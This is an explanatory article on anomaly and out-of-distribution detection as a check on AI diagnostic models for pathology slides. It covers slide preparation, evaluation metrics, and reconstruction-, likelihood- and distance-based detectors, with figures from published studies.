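# Anomaly detection as a safety check on AI diagnosis of tissue slides

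## Tissue slides, diagnostic models and unfamiliar cases

Anomaly detection in digital pathology automatically finds tissue slides, or regions of slides, that differ from what a computer model has learned to treat as normal. Researchers propose it as a check on diagnostic models, which are AI models that return a diagnosis for every scanned slide, including slides unlike anything in their training data. An anomaly detector separately scores how unusual each slide is. If the score passes a threshold, a pathologist looks at the slide before anyone relies on the AI diagnosis.

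At present, a pathologist has to confirm every AI diagnosis. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) attribute this to uncommon diseases, which can appear in any routine case and which existing models misread or miss. A reliable anomaly detector would let a laboratory focus this checking on the slides that most need it.

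### From biopsy to AI diagnosis

Laboratory staff fix a biopsy, a small piece of tissue, in formalin to preserve it. They then remove the water, embed the tissue in paraffin wax and cut the block into slices. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical thickness of a slice as 4–5 micrometres. Staff mount a slice on glass and stain it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the surrounding cytoplasm pink.

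Laboratories prepare and scan slides differently. At Bicêtre Hospital in France, the setting of *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, biopsies spend at least 6 hours in formalin and surgical specimens 24 to 48 hours. Technicians there cut slices of 3 micrometres, add a third dye, safran, and use one scanner model for biopsies and another for surgical specimens. Fixation, slice thickness and dye all affect the colours in the final image, even when the slide has been prepared correctly.

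The scanner picks focus points across the slide, photographs the tissue in tiles or strips and stitches them into a whole-slide image. *Computational pathology* (Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most laboratories scan at 20× magnification, about 0.5 micrometres per pixel, or at 40×, about 0.25. At 40×, an image of one square centimetre of tissue is 40,000 pixels on each side, which is 1.6 billion pixels in total and 4.8 gigabytes before compression.

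Few models can process an image of that size whole, so software cuts it into small squares called patches and discards the empty background. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 512 × 512 pixels at 20× magnification, or roughly 1,500 patches for a square centimetre of tissue. A foundation model (a large network pretrained on many slides) then converts each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that describes the patch's appearance. Another network combines the embeddings, usually weighting some patches more than others, and produces a score for each diagnosis on its list.

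### Why the model must pick from its list

The usual last step turns those scores into percentages. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores for the listed diagnoses, the model gives diagnosis *c* the share

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …].

The shares of the listed diagnoses always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "something else". With two diagnoses, the leading one gets at least 50% on any slide. The shares also depend only on the gap between the raw scores. In a two-diagnosis model, a gap of 3 produces a confidence of 95%, whether it comes from a textbook tumour or from a chance resemblance in a type of tissue that was not in the training data.

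In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022), Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a model on 941 slides to tell two lung cancers apart, adenocarcinoma (which tends to form glands) and squamous cell carcinoma. They then gave it 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither type, so neither answer could be right. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each patch through the network 30 times with random parts of it switched off, and measured the spread of the answers. They then used a cutoff fixed on the training data to separate confident diagnoses from unconfident ones.

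The cutoff marked 3,153 of the slides (78.5%) as low-confidence. The model confidently diagnosed the other 862, calling 412 squamous cell carcinoma and 450 adenocarcinoma, and all of these diagnoses were necessarily wrong. The network is of an older type than today's pathology foundation models, so the exact share may differ for them. However, any model that ends in the same calculation can still only choose from a fixed list of diagnoses.

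### Three kinds of unfamiliar slide

Melanoma, a skin cancer, occasionally spreads to the stomach. Dippel and colleagues collected slides at the Charité hospital in Berlin, drawing on archives back to 2000 for rare findings. Their stomach collection has four slides of this condition and 961 of common findings. Four slides are far too few to train a classifier to recognize the condition, and many other rare diagnoses also have too few.

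Pathologists call processing and scanning defects artefacts. For example, an air bubble trapped under the cover glass can make the scanner choose the wrong focus point and blur the tissue around the bubble. The patient may have a common disease that the diagnostic model handles well on a sharp image.

**A change of scanner, stain or organ.** The Berlin slides came from a 3DHistech scanner. For an outside test, Dippel and colleagues used slides from a Munich hospital with a Leica scanner. A different scanner can show the same disease in different colours. The change is larger when a model built for H&E slides receives one stained by immunohistochemistry, which marks a chosen protein, or when a lung model receives a colon slide by mistake.

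*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides these differences into covariate shifts and semantic shifts. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the set of correct labels stays the same. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so the distribution of labels changes too. A new scanner causes a covariate shift, while a new disease causes a semantic shift. An artefact is also a covariate shift, though a severe artefact can destroy the detail needed for diagnosis.

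When a disease is missing from the diagnostic model's list of diagnoses, any answer the model gives is wrong, so a flag is always useful. When only the scanner has changed, the diagnosis may still be right, and a flag may waste a pathologist's time. Dippel and colleagues wanted to find disease, so they adjusted the colours of their images to make the detector less sensitive to the scanner, and they were pleased that artefacts scored lower than disease. A detector built this way is probably a weaker check on slide quality.

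It is harder to decide whether a slide from a different organ is unfamiliar, and researchers have treated such slides in opposite ways. Dolezal and colleagues also gave their lung model 2,456 adenocarcinomas from the breast, colon, pancreas and other organs. The model made confident predictions on 1,458 of them and named the right cell type in 95.2% of those cases, which the researchers counted as a success. Kahya and colleagues class breast, colon and pancreatic adenocarcinomas as slides that a lung model should refuse. Both positions are reasonable, because whether a slide is unfamiliar depends on the model's job, which is to identify the type of cell in the first case and the type of lung cancer in the second.

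Researchers call input unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), and describe it as "near" or "far" depending on how closely it resembles that data. Kahya and colleagues rank OOD slides by appearance, not by danger to the patient. For their lung model, immunohistochemistry slides are very far, glioblastoma, a brain tumour, is far, breast adenocarcinoma is near, and rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma are very near.

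### Anomaly detection and OOD detection

Yang and colleagues define anomaly detection as finding samples that deviate from a predefined idea of what is normal. It treats all normal samples as one group. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for samples from outside the training distribution, mainly samples of new classes, and the system usually also has to classify the familiar samples correctly.

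In the lung cancer example, a developer could train an anomaly detector on all the adenocarcinoma and squamous slides as one unlabelled pool. An OOD detector would normally use the labels. The one Kahya and colleagues built keeps a separate reference description for each cancer and scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest description.

Researchers distinguish anomaly detection from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in different ways. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree about the labels but add that anomaly detection deals with perceptual oddities and OOD detection with new categories. Yang and colleagues allow anomaly detection to cover both. Some authors use the two terms interchangeably, as the survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes. In pathology, Dippel and colleagues distinguish the methods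 by whether they separate the normal classes. This distinction is the most useful for a hospital because it determines whether somebody has to label the training slides. Both methods produce a score and apply a threshold to it, so "anomaly detector" can refer to either wherever the labels make no difference.

Neither method is designed to catch a diagnostic model's mistakes on familiar cases. If the model calls a typical lung adenocarcinoma a squamous cell carcinoma, the slide contains nothing unusual for a detector to flag. Lu and colleagues list finding such errors as a separate task, misclassification detection.

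### Two meanings of "normal"

A detector learns from a set of slides or patches called its normal pool. If the pool contains only healthy tissue, a perfect detector flags every disease, common or rare. Most earlier pathology studies tested detectors on a single disease, such as breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Success on that test is little evidence of how well a detector would find any other disease.

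A detector that treats only healthy tissue as normal would flag many slides in routine diagnosis. Of the 961 stomach slides with common findings in the Berlin collection, only 230 showed normal tissue. A flawless detector of this kind would flag the other 731, all of which show some form of gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. In the colon, it would flag 505 of 1,012 slides.

Dippel and colleagues therefore put healthy tissue and common findings together in the normal pool. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of their cases, and the detector was meant to flag the rest. It should not flag gastritis, for example, because the diagnostic model is supposed to identify it. This works only if the diseases in the normal pool match those the diagnostic model covers, since neither system would catch a disease that is in the pool but missing from the diagnostic model's list.

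The contents of a wide pool depend on the organ. A hyperplastic polyp, a benign growth, is common in the colon and counts as normal there, but Dippel and colleagues treat it as an anomaly in the stomach. They left low-grade adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, out of the training data. These are also common in the colon, but their cells shade into the high-grade form that the detector must catch.

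### How to measure a detector

Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 100 slides, of which 20 are anomalous and 80 are familiar and properly prepared. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous slides | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Familiar slides | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All slides | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of anomalous slides that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The 4 anomalous slides it does not flag are missed detections. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar slides that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Some studies calculate these rates from patches, or from the area that pathologists have marked as anomalous, instead of whole slides.

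A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity means very little without its false-alarm rate. The *miss rate at 5% false alarms* is the share of anomalous slides that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar slides pass. In the table, it is 4 of 20, or 20%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous slide scores higher than a random familiar one. The 20 anomalous and 80 familiar slides form 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the anomalous slide scores higher in 1,520 of them, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

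A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar cases. When Kahya and colleagues tested their lung detector on skin melanoma slides, the average AUROC was 0.945, yet at a 5% false alarm rate the detector accepted 34% of the melanomas. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no laboratory would choose because they would cause too many false alarms.

None of these measures depends on how common anomalies are, but the proportion of flags that are correct does. In the table, 16 of the 20 flags are correct. If only 10 slides in 1,000 were anomalous, the same detector would produce 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones.

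Papers also differ in which class they call positive. Dippel and colleagues count anomalies as positives, so their "anomaly sensitivity" is sensitivity as defined above. Yang and colleagues count normal samples as positives, as do Kahya and colleagues in their main error measure. Under this convention, a "true positive rate" of 95% means that 95% of familiar slides pass, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%. The "false positive rate" is the share of anomalous slides that pass, or the miss rate. Many OOD papers report the miss rate at 5% false alarms as FPR95, which readers could mistake for a false-alarm rate.

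AUROC is the same whether familiar or unfamiliar slides count as positives, provided that the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, changes with that choice. For one set of pancreatic cancers, Kahya and colleagues report 0.99 with familiar slides as positives and 0.87 with unfamiliar ones, using the same detector on the same slides. From here on, anomalous slides are always the positives, and figures from papers with the opposite convention are converted to match.

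## Scoring a patch by how badly a model reconstructs it

To calculate an AUROC or a miss rate, researchers first need an anomaly score for each patch or slide. One way to obtain a score is to train a model to rebuild patches of normal tissue, then measure how far each rebuilt patch differs from the original. The training set contains no unfamiliar tissue, so the model should rebuild such tissue poorly. For a patch x with N pixel values and a reconstruction x̂, the usual score is the mean squared error:

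s(x) = (1/N) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_N − x̂_N)²].

Most studies of anomaly detection in pathology images score patches by reconstruction error, according to Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*. They warn that comparing the original and reconstructed patches pixel by pixel can give too much weight to edges and background and miss larger differences in the tissue. Some detectors therefore add a perceptual error, which compares the features that another network extracts from the two patches.

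### Autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

The early detectors used autoencoders, which compress a patch into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the patch from that list. Because the list is so short, it has room only for patterns that recur in the training data.

The size of the bottleneck is hard to choose. If it is too small, even normal tissue comes out blurred and scores high, but if it is too large, the model can copy almost any image, including an abnormal one. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) tested this on everyday images with an autoencoder that rebuilds pictures from a stored bank of normal patterns. Using a deeper version with a larger bank raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 when they trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The same change lowered the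 AUROC from 0.986 to 0.893 when the training images were house numbers and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of animals and vehicles.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce sharper images. Developers train a generator alongside a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. To score a patch, the detector searches for the closest image the generator can produce and measures how much the patch differs from it. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for much of this work.

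### How a diffusion model scores a patch

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionQC*, a study of artefact detection, turn that ability into a score in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the patch into a grid of numbers, z₀, with C values at each position. Some other detectors skip this step and work on the pixels directly.
2. The software chooses a noise step t, draws random noise ε of the same shape as the grid, and mixes the two: z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.
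3. A network receives the mixture and the value of t, and returns a prediction of the noise, ε̂.
4. The software compares the predicted noise with the noise it added. At position (i, j), the squared error is

e(i, j) = (1/C) × Σ_c [ε(i, j, c) − ε̂(i, j, c)]².

The number ᾱ_t sets how much of the patch remains after t steps. It equals (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t), where each β is the small amount of noise added at one step. It starts near 1, when the patch is almost clean, and falls towards 0, when only noise is left.

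The errors form a map of the patch. In *DiffusionQC*, each position on the map covers 8 × 8 pixels, so a patch of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels yields 16,384 errors. Averaging them gives a single score for the patch.

Training minimises the same squared error on normal patches, over many values of t. To separate the noise from the tissue, the network must estimate the tissue, which it has learned to do only from normal patches. When the tissue looks different from those patches, the network's estimate should be wrong, and so should its noise prediction.

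A little algebra shows that this is still a reconstruction error. Solving the mixing formula for the clean patch, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives an estimate ẑ₀. The difference between the patch and the estimate then satisfies

‖z₀ − ẑ₀‖² = [(1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t] × ‖ε − ε̂‖².

The factor in brackets depends only on t, so both errors rank the patches in the same order if every patch has the same t. Scores computed at different values of t would not be comparable, which is why Wang, Zhou and colleagues fix t at 800 for every image.

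Other detectors carry out the full reconstruction. They add noise up to step t, remove it over many small steps, and compare the result with the original image. This produces a picture that a pathologist can inspect, but it requires many passes through the network, whereas the noise-prediction score requires one.

### What the noise level changes

The choice of t works like the size of an autoencoder's bottleneck, except that users can change it after training. Graham and colleagues use 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0015 to 0.0195. If β rises in equal amounts, the weights in the mixing formula work out as follows:

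| Noise step t | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

At a low t, the noise hides only the patch's fine detail. The score is therefore sensitive to small features, such as the texture inside a nucleus or a sharp edge. Larger structures remain visible, so the model can reproduce an abnormal gland by keeping its outline.

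At a higher t, the noise also hides larger structures, and the model fills them in from what it learned about normal tissue. It can then replace an abnormal arrangement of cells with a normal one, which gives a large reconstruction error. If t is too high, almost nothing of the original patch remains, so the model generates plausible but unrelated normal tissue, and even a normal patch scores high.

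Graham and colleagues saw this change in a model trained on photographs of house numbers. Its reconstructions of familiar images resembled the originals up to about t = 500–600. Unfamiliar images began to change at around t = 100 and were almost unrecognisable by t = 400. Above about t = 700, the outputs looked more like newly generated images than reconstructions. These limits apply to images of 32 × 32 pixels. Larger images keep more structure under the same amount of noise, so their useful range probably extends higher. The range also depends on the noise schedule, because two models can add different amounts of noise by the same step.

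The type of noise matters too. AnoDDPM, a diffusion detector for medical images, replaces ordinary independent noise with simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* explains that this disrupts large, gradual structures more effectively. When Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM to judge whole images instead of finding local defects, it performed worse with simplex noise, and they went back to ordinary noise.

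To avoid choosing a single t, they rebuilt each image from 100 noise levels. They measured the squared error and a perceptual error for each reconstruction, put the 200 measurements on a common scale using normal images, and averaged them. This detector beat the best competing method on 13 of 15 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. Its AUROC was at least 0.993 at telling body parts and scan types apart on small medical scans, but these differ much more than normal and cancerous tissue do on a slide.

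### Two tests on lymph nodes

Researchers often test these detectors on lymph nodes because pathologists routinely search the nodes for metastases, deposits of cancer that have spread from elsewhere. Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, also includes outlines of the metastases.

In *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024), Linmans, Raya and colleagues applied AnoDDPM to the complete Camelyon16 test set, using fast sampling to make whole slides manageable. The model tended to replace anomalous tissue with more benign-looking tissue, as the method requires. It reached AUROCs of up to 0.941 and 0.869 on two patch-level tasks, outperforming the other detectors they tested that learn without labelled anomalies, but they found a significant gap between it and models trained with labels. Both AUROCs describe patches,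 so they do not show how many metastatic slides the detector would flag.

A year later, Wang, Byeon and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology-Informed Latent Diffusion Model for Anomaly Detection in Lymph Node Metastasis*, tried to steer the reconstruction towards normal tissue with words. They compiled 74 keywords describing normal lymph nodes, and a pathologist checked the list. For each patch, CONCH, a model trained on 1.17 million captioned pathology images, selects the five keywords that match best, weighted by how closely they match. The diffusion model then rebuilds the patch with these keywords as a prompt, so its output should look like normal tissue even if the input contains cancer.

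Wang, Byeon and colleagues trained the detector on 1,373,475 patches cut from 643 normal slides of lymph nodes from around the stomach, collected at two hospital sites. They tested it on 58 normal and 57 metastatic slides from the same sites, and then, without retraining, on 80 normal and 49 metastatic breast slides from Camelyon16. The second test changes both the organ and the hospital, so it cannot separate their effects.

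They calculated two scores for each slide, one from the highest patch score and one from the average of the very high patch scores. The slide columns below give the higher of the two AUROCs.

| Detector | Stomach patches | Breast patches | Stomach slides | Breast slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN (f-AnoGAN) | 0.229 | 0.174 | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 0.925 | 0.658 | 0.962 | 0.661 |
| AnoDDPM | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.938 | 0.499 |
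| Diffusion with keywords | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.675 |

The keyword detector has the highest score in every column, but its near-perfect result on stomach slides is probably too favourable. Wang, Byeon and colleagues tried eight values of t, kept the one that classified the stomach test slides best (t = 674), and reported the result on those same slides. The stomach set also included no small metastases, as all were more than 2 millimetres across.

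On the breast slides, the AUROC fell to 0.675, although the detector still ranked individual patches fairly well. Small metastases explain part of the fall. When the researchers kept only the 22 metastatic slides with a deposit larger than 2 millimetres, the AUROC rose to 0.806. A slide also contains thousands of normal patches, and a few high scores among them can make a healthy slide look abnormal.

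The detector also wrongly flagged about 19% of patches on normal stomach slides and 17% on normal breast slides, using the average patch score of each test set as the threshold. A hospital could not copy this threshold directly, because the average depends on how much cancer the test set contains.

AnoDDPM scored 0.686 on breast patches after Wang, Byeon and colleagues retrained it on stomach nodes. Because the test was on a new organ, this score does not contradict the higher figures of Linmans and colleagues.

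The effect of the keywords themselves is less clear. In the published reviews, one reviewer worried that some keywords appeared more often for metastatic patches and could reveal the answer. The researchers replied that all 74 describe normal tissue and that they used the same list for training and testing. That rules out keywords that name cancer, but the mix of keywords could still differ between normal and metastatic patches. Another reviewer asked for an experiment that varied the prompts, which the researchers had not run. Their detector also uses a different image model from AnoDDPM, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the keywords.

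### Why abnormal tissue can get a low score

The method relies on a model rebuilding normal tissue well and everything else badly, but training only rewards the first. A model that learns to draw nuclei, fibres and cell borders accurately may be able to combine them into tissue that was never in its training set. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes this as a key limitation in medical scans, where powerful decoders tend to reproduce the anomalies as well.

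Wang, Byeon and colleagues found that their version of AnoDDPM rebuilt parts of metastases in lymph nodes, including irregular nuclei and fibrous tissue, which made the difference between input and output smaller than it should have been. But Linmans and colleagues had earlier found that AnoDDPM replaced anomalies with benign-looking tissue. These findings can both be true because the outcome depends on the training data, the noise level and the tissue.

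A related problem is that large pretrained generators may already have learned to reproduce anomalies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues started from PixCell, a model trained on a large and varied collection of tissue images. The collection still contained artefacts, so the model had learned to generate them, and the researchers had to fine-tune it on clean patches. A generator trained on all available slides may likewise have learned what many rare diseases look like.

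One remedy is to hide part of the image and rebuild it from its surroundings. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes the detector pDDPM, which adds noise to one region at a time and leaves the neighbouring regions clean. This gives the model normal context and improves the detail of the reconstruction. The method should work less well when disease fills the whole patch, because the surroundings are abnormal too.

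Simple textures cause a different failure. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a smooth, unfamiliar patch has a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that outputs only the patch's average colour has a mean squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025. A normal patch full of small dark nuclei might have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04. If the model reproduces 90% of that variance, the error is still 0.004. The normal patch gets the higher anomaly score, even though the model reconstructed it far better.

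Graham and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary photographs. An autoencoder trained on house numbers separated them from photographs of animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 0.994. When they trained it on the animals and vehicles instead and treated the house numbers as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.032. The house numbers have simpler textures, so the autoencoder almost always reconstructed them with less error than the familiar photographs.

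The GAN in the lymph-node study also ranked most pairs the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.229 and 0.174. Texture may explain this, because a normal lymph node is packed with small dark cells, while some tumour patches are more uniform. Reversing the score would have worked well here, but a laboratory cannot know in advance whether to reverse it for the next unfamiliar disease.

Changing how the software compares the images can help more than changing the noise. Graham and colleagues used 100 noise levels, with animals and vehicles as the familiar images. When house numbers were the unfamiliar images, squared error alone gave an AUROC of only 0.402, while perceptual error alone gave 0.985. When photographs of faces were the unfamiliar images, squared error scored 0.703 and perceptual error 0.505. This is the reason for combining the two errors, although the combined score still reached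 only 0.685 on the faces.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable

Some generative models can estimate how probable an image is, and a detector can use this likelihood instead of a reconstruction error. The model learns the distribution p(x) of normal images, and the detector flags any image for which p(x) is low. This seems to avoid the problem of an overly capable generator, since a better model should estimate probabilities more accurately.

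In practice, a model can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Graham and colleagues trained a likelihood model on photographs of animals and vehicles, and it rated house numbers as more probable, with an AUROC of 0.061. With clothing as the familiar set and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.085. The same reversal can occur with tissue. In the study by Wang, Byeon and colleagues, the likelihood from a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic type of autoencoder, scored 0.325 on breast patches and 0.498, about chance, on stomach patches.

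A simplified model shows how this is possible. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose each varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = constant − ½ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₃₀₇₂²).

The squares add up to about 3,072 for a typical image from this distribution and to 0 for a flat grey image with every value at zero, so the grey image's log-likelihood is about 1,536 higher. Yet the model would almost never generate the grey image, because there are so many varied images that together they hold almost all the probability, even though each has a lower density. Real image models are more complicated, but a smooth unfamiliar patch can get a higher likelihood in a similar way.

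Researchers have proposed several corrections. A typicality test flags an image if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, this raised the AUROC from 0.061 to 0.886 for animals and vehicles against house numbers, but lowered it from 0.523 to 0.403 when the unfamiliar images were faces. Another method adjusts the likelihood for the complexity of the image. In the lymph node experiments, it reached an AUROC of 0.793 on stomach patches and 0.775 on breast patches, much higher than the unadjusted likelihood but lower than the keyword detector. Graham and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that every correction of this kind remains vulnerable to some unfamiliar data.

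Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, detect unfamiliar images using the path that a diffusion model defines from each image to pure noise. They measure how quickly the path changes and how sharply it bends, instead of using likelihood or reconstruction. One diffusion model can work for many sets of familiar images, and they report results competitive with methods that train a new model for each set.

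### Likelihood in a foundation model's feature space

Likelihood still has good theoretical support. The best possible test for deciding which of two known distributions an image came from compares p_familiar(x) with p_unfamiliar(x). If unfamiliar images are spread evenly over all possibilities, p_unfamiliar(x) is constant, and the test depends only on p_familiar(x), the image's likelihood under the familiar distribution. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the optimal detector under this assumption.

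However, almost all images drawn uniformly from pixel space are coloured static. Scanned tissue, healthy or diseased, occupies a tiny and very uneven part of that space. Likelihoods also depend on how the image is represented, because stretching one part of the space lowers the density there. An unfamiliar image can therefore be probable in one representation and improbable in another.

Järve and colleagues therefore asked whether the problem comes from using likelihood at all or from computing it on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the features that ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, extracts from images, so the detector estimates the likelihood of those features instead of the pixels. ResNet-18 is a general-purpose network, but the same design can use the embeddings of a pathology foundation model.

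*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) takes this approach with several pretrained encoders. The detector moves an embedding z along a smooth path to pure noise, where the probability density has a known formula. If the path follows dz/dt = f(z, t), then

log p(z₀) = log p_noise(z_T) + ∫ div f(z_t, t) dt,

with the integral running from t = 0 to T. The last term keeps account of how much the space around the embedding expands or contracts on the way. The software can approximate it numerically, and it never has to turn the embedding back into an image. A strong image generator therefore cannot hide an anomaly by drawing it well.

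With embeddings from UNI, a pathology foundation model, this likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.894 in a test on tumour patches, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed about 45% of the unfamiliar patches. The choice of encoder affected the results more than the choice of score, so a detector can only detect differences that its embeddings preserve. A detector that uses embeddings can also skip the generative model and measure how far a patch lies from known tissue.

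## Scoring a patch or slide by its distance from known tissue

An embedding represents an image as a list of numbers, so software can compare two images by comparing their lists. CONCH represents each patch with 512 numbers, and TITAN, a foundation model for whole slides, represents each slide with 768. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the points for similar tissue are usually close together. A detector can store the points for known tissue and score a new patch or slide by its distance from them.

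Measuring this distance takes little extra computation, because diagnostic models now typically run on ready-made embeddings of the same kind, according to *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026). However, the distance depends on everything in the embedding, including traces of the scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that these traces are weaker in slide embeddings such as TITAN's than in patch embeddings.

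### Distance to the nearest normal patches

The simplest detector stores the embedding of every patch in the normal pool. For a new patch x, it finds the k closest stored patches, n₁ to n_k, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/k) × [‖x − n₁‖ + … + ‖x − n_k‖].

Here ‖x − n‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Some versions use only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

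This score needs no training, no labels and no assumption about the shape of the normal data. Fat, muscle and glands can form separate clusters, and a normal patch only has to be close to one of them.

The choice of k matters when the normal pool includes a few tumour patches by mistake. With k = 1, a new patch of the same tumour gets a low score because one stored tumour patch is close to it. With k = 10, it needs ten close neighbours to score that low. But a large k also raises the score of rare normal structures. If only five stored patches show nerve, at least five of a new nerve patch's ten nearest neighbours must be other tissue.

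The main practical drawback is storage. A pool of 1,000 slides with 1,500 patches each gives 1.5 million embeddings, or about 3 gigabytes at 512 numbers per patch. Comparing one new slide of 1,500 patches with all of them takes 2.25 billion distance calculations. PatchCore, a widely used detector of this type, reduces the work by storing only a representative subset of the embeddings.

### Mahalanobis distance

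Straight-line distance treats every direction in the embedding space alike, but normal patches may vary a lot in one direction, perhaps with stain strength, and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this variation, so the same departure counts for more in directions where normal patches vary less.

The detector first calculates the mean embedding μ_c of each known class c. It then calculates one covariance matrix S for all N training examples, which describes how much each number varies around its class mean and which numbers vary together:

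S = (1/N) × Σ_c Σ_i (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ,

where the inner sum runs over the examples h_i of class c. The distance from a new embedding h to class c is

D_c(h) = √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)],

and the anomaly score is the smallest of these distances.

Consider an invented embedding with only two numbers and two known lung cancers. The mean is (0, 0) for adenocarcinoma and (0, 6) for squamous cell carcinoma. The covariance matrix has 5 in both diagonal positions and 4 in the other two, so the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Its inverse has 5/9 on the diagonal and −4/9 elsewhere. For a patch that differs from a class mean by a in the first number and b in the second, the formula becomes

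D² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9.

A patch at (3, 3) has D² = (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2 from adenocarcinoma, so its distance is 1.41. For a patch at (3, −3), the middle term changes sign and D² = (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18.

| Patch | Straight-line distance to adenocarcinoma | Mahalanobis distance to adenocarcinoma | Mahalanobis distance to squamous cell carcinoma | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
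| (3, −3) | 4.24 | 4.24 | 8.60 | 4.24 |

Both patches are the same straight-line distance from the adenocarcinoma mean. The second scores three times as high because one of its numbers is above the mean and the other is below it, which rarely happens in the familiar cancers. If each cancer follows a normal distribution, 95% of its patches lie within 2.45 of its mean, and a detector with that threshold would flag only the second patch.

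That threshold does not work for a real embedding. Under the same assumption, a typical familiar patch in an embedding of 768 numbers lies about √768, or 28, from the mean. A laboratory therefore has to set the threshold from the scores of familiar slides.

The classes share one covariance matrix because a matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 separate values, far too many to estimate from a class with few examples. Sharing a matrix assumes that every class varies in the same way. If necrosis varies much more than healthy liver, for example, a threshold that suits liver will reject a lot of ordinary necrosis.

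### Similarity to a prototype

A prototype detector represents each class with one vector w_c and ignores how much the class varies. It scales the new embedding z and every prototype to length 1, then measures their cosine similarity, zᵀw_c. This is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The anomaly score is

s(z) = 1 − max_c zᵀw_c.

For vectors of length 1, ‖z − w_c‖² = 2 − 2zᵀw_c, so the prototype most similar to z is also the closest by Euclidean distance. A prototype score is therefore like a Mahalanobis distance that treats every direction alike. It would give the same score to two slides equally far from a prototype, even if one differed in a way that familiar slides never do. But the detector needs very little data, because a single example can serve as a prototype.

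### Feature distances against reconstruction

Cui and colleagues compared 23 general-purpose anomaly detectors on artificial patterns, industrial defects, and three sets of pathology images. The pathology images showed mouse kidneys, the Camelyon16 lymph nodes, and colon biopsies from people with and without Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Detectors that model the distribution of features had an average AUROC of 0.692. Distillation detectors, which train a small network to copy a larger one on normal images and measure where the copy fails, averaged 0.600, and reconstruction detectors averaged 0.564.

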